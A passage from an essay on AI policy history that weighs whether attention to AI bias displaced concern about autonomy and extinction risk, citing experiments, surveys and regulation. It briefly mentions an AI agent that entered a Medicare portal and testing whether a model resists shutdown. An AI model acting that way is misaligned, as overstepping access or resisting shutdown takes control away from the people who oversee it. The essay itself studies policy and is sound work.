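Some people did want to move attention from advanced AI to present harms, as in Buolamwini's remark to Congress about "dumb AI". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, while important, may distract from pressing current issues. One warned that the scenarios in these stories are not necessarily the greatest risk just because they are easy to talk about.

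When officials explained why they gave advanced AI a low priority, the White House said that human-level AI was decades away, and the European expert group said that its members could not agree on whether it was realistic. Neither said that discrimination had to be addressed first.

Governments also discussed autonomy throughout the period, though often in other forums. Talks on autonomous weapons began at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments set up a formal expert group in 2016 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding, and countries disagreed about whether to ban some weapons. They argued mainly about human control, with biased data as a side issue.

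Self-driving cars are an even clearer counterexample, because regulators imposed duties on their makers. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the safety driver was looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety management and the state's oversight. In June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California did not pass a similar requirement for developers of frontier models until more than four years later.

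Concern about AI autonomy also appeared in newspapers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI. The study was published in 2017, so it covers only the beginning of the 2016 to 2026 period.

These examples weaken the general claim that concern about bias displaced concern about autonomy, but a narrower version could still be true. Diplomats dealt with weapons and transport regulators dealt with cars, while the officials writing general AI policy concentrated on decisions about people, such as hiring and credit. An agent that acts on computer networks, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, fell outside all three areas. The focus on bias may have made that gap harder to notice, but until about 2023 few such agents existed, apart from narrow programs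 such as those used in financial trading.

### Evidence on whether one concern crowds out another

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the opposite claim, that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. Across three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then asked about their concerns.

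Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it without reducing their concern about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The result makes it less likely that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It applies only partly to the claim that bias crowded out autonomy. Worry about present harms was already strong, so a headline might not easily weaken it. Worry about extinction was weaker and may be easier to displace. One group in the experiments read about present harms, so the same design could test whether doing so reduces worry about extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion is about whether reading about extinction reduces worry about present harms.

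A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

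Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions as well as individuals. They broke the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction:

- Hype and investment increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
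- Politicians write laws about future AI.

For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported. The surge in investment, for example, is easier to explain by the success of ChatGPT. On legislation, they pointed out that Governor Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order covered both present and future dangers. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.)

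Some of this evidence is out of date, since Newsom later signed SB 53. The British institute's decision to drop bias and the EU code's shorter list of mandatory risks are among the best examples of an institution narrowing its attention, and both gave bias less attention. Neither proves that talk of extinction caused the change.

The same questions help in assessing the claim that attention to bias crowded out attention to autonomy. Bias certainly received a great deal of attention, but there is little evidence that this caused the neglect of advanced AI, because officials gave other reasons for it. Bias could still have distracted them in principle, and Swoboda and colleagues concede one way this might happen. People who worry about present harms may want developers to clean biased and toxic text from their datasets, while people who worry about extinction may think this would achieve nothing.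 A developer with a fixed safety budget then has to choose between cleaning data and, say, testing whether the model resists being switched off. This kind of conflict arises from the choice of remedy and would disappear if both groups favoured testing the finished model.

### Reused tools and growing capability

Model cards are the best example of a tool that work on bias may have built for later rules. But California's frontier law would probably look much the same without them, because developers would have reported their tests in some other format. The more demanding parts of the later rules mostly came from outside work on bias, and limits based on computing power have no equivalent in bias law.

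Growing capability explains the timing better. Even people who took extinction seriously did not think the AI of the time could cause it. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that it was too limited in what it could do and where people used it. They cited a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Of those researchers, 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks and 12% wanted less. Concern was therefore common among experts while bias dominated policy, but most experts expected to have decades.

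New rules and institutions followed quickly once people could use a capable model themselves. Britain announced its taskforce five months after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models two months later, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. The release of ChatGPT could explain this timing even if concern about bias had not distracted anyone beforehand.

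Capability only partly explains the rush to legislate after ChatGPT, though. In 2020, GPT-3 could already perform tasks that nobody had trained it for, and specialists warned about it, but no comparable rush followed. ChatGPT came from the same family of models, and its popularity may have mattered to politicians as much as any new ability.

Capability does not explain what the first drafts contained either. France's 2022 draft extended the data requirements for high-risk software to general-purpose models, but it did not extend the article on human oversight to them. The draft never became law, but it is the clearest sign that the existing focus on data affected how officials first approached more general systems.
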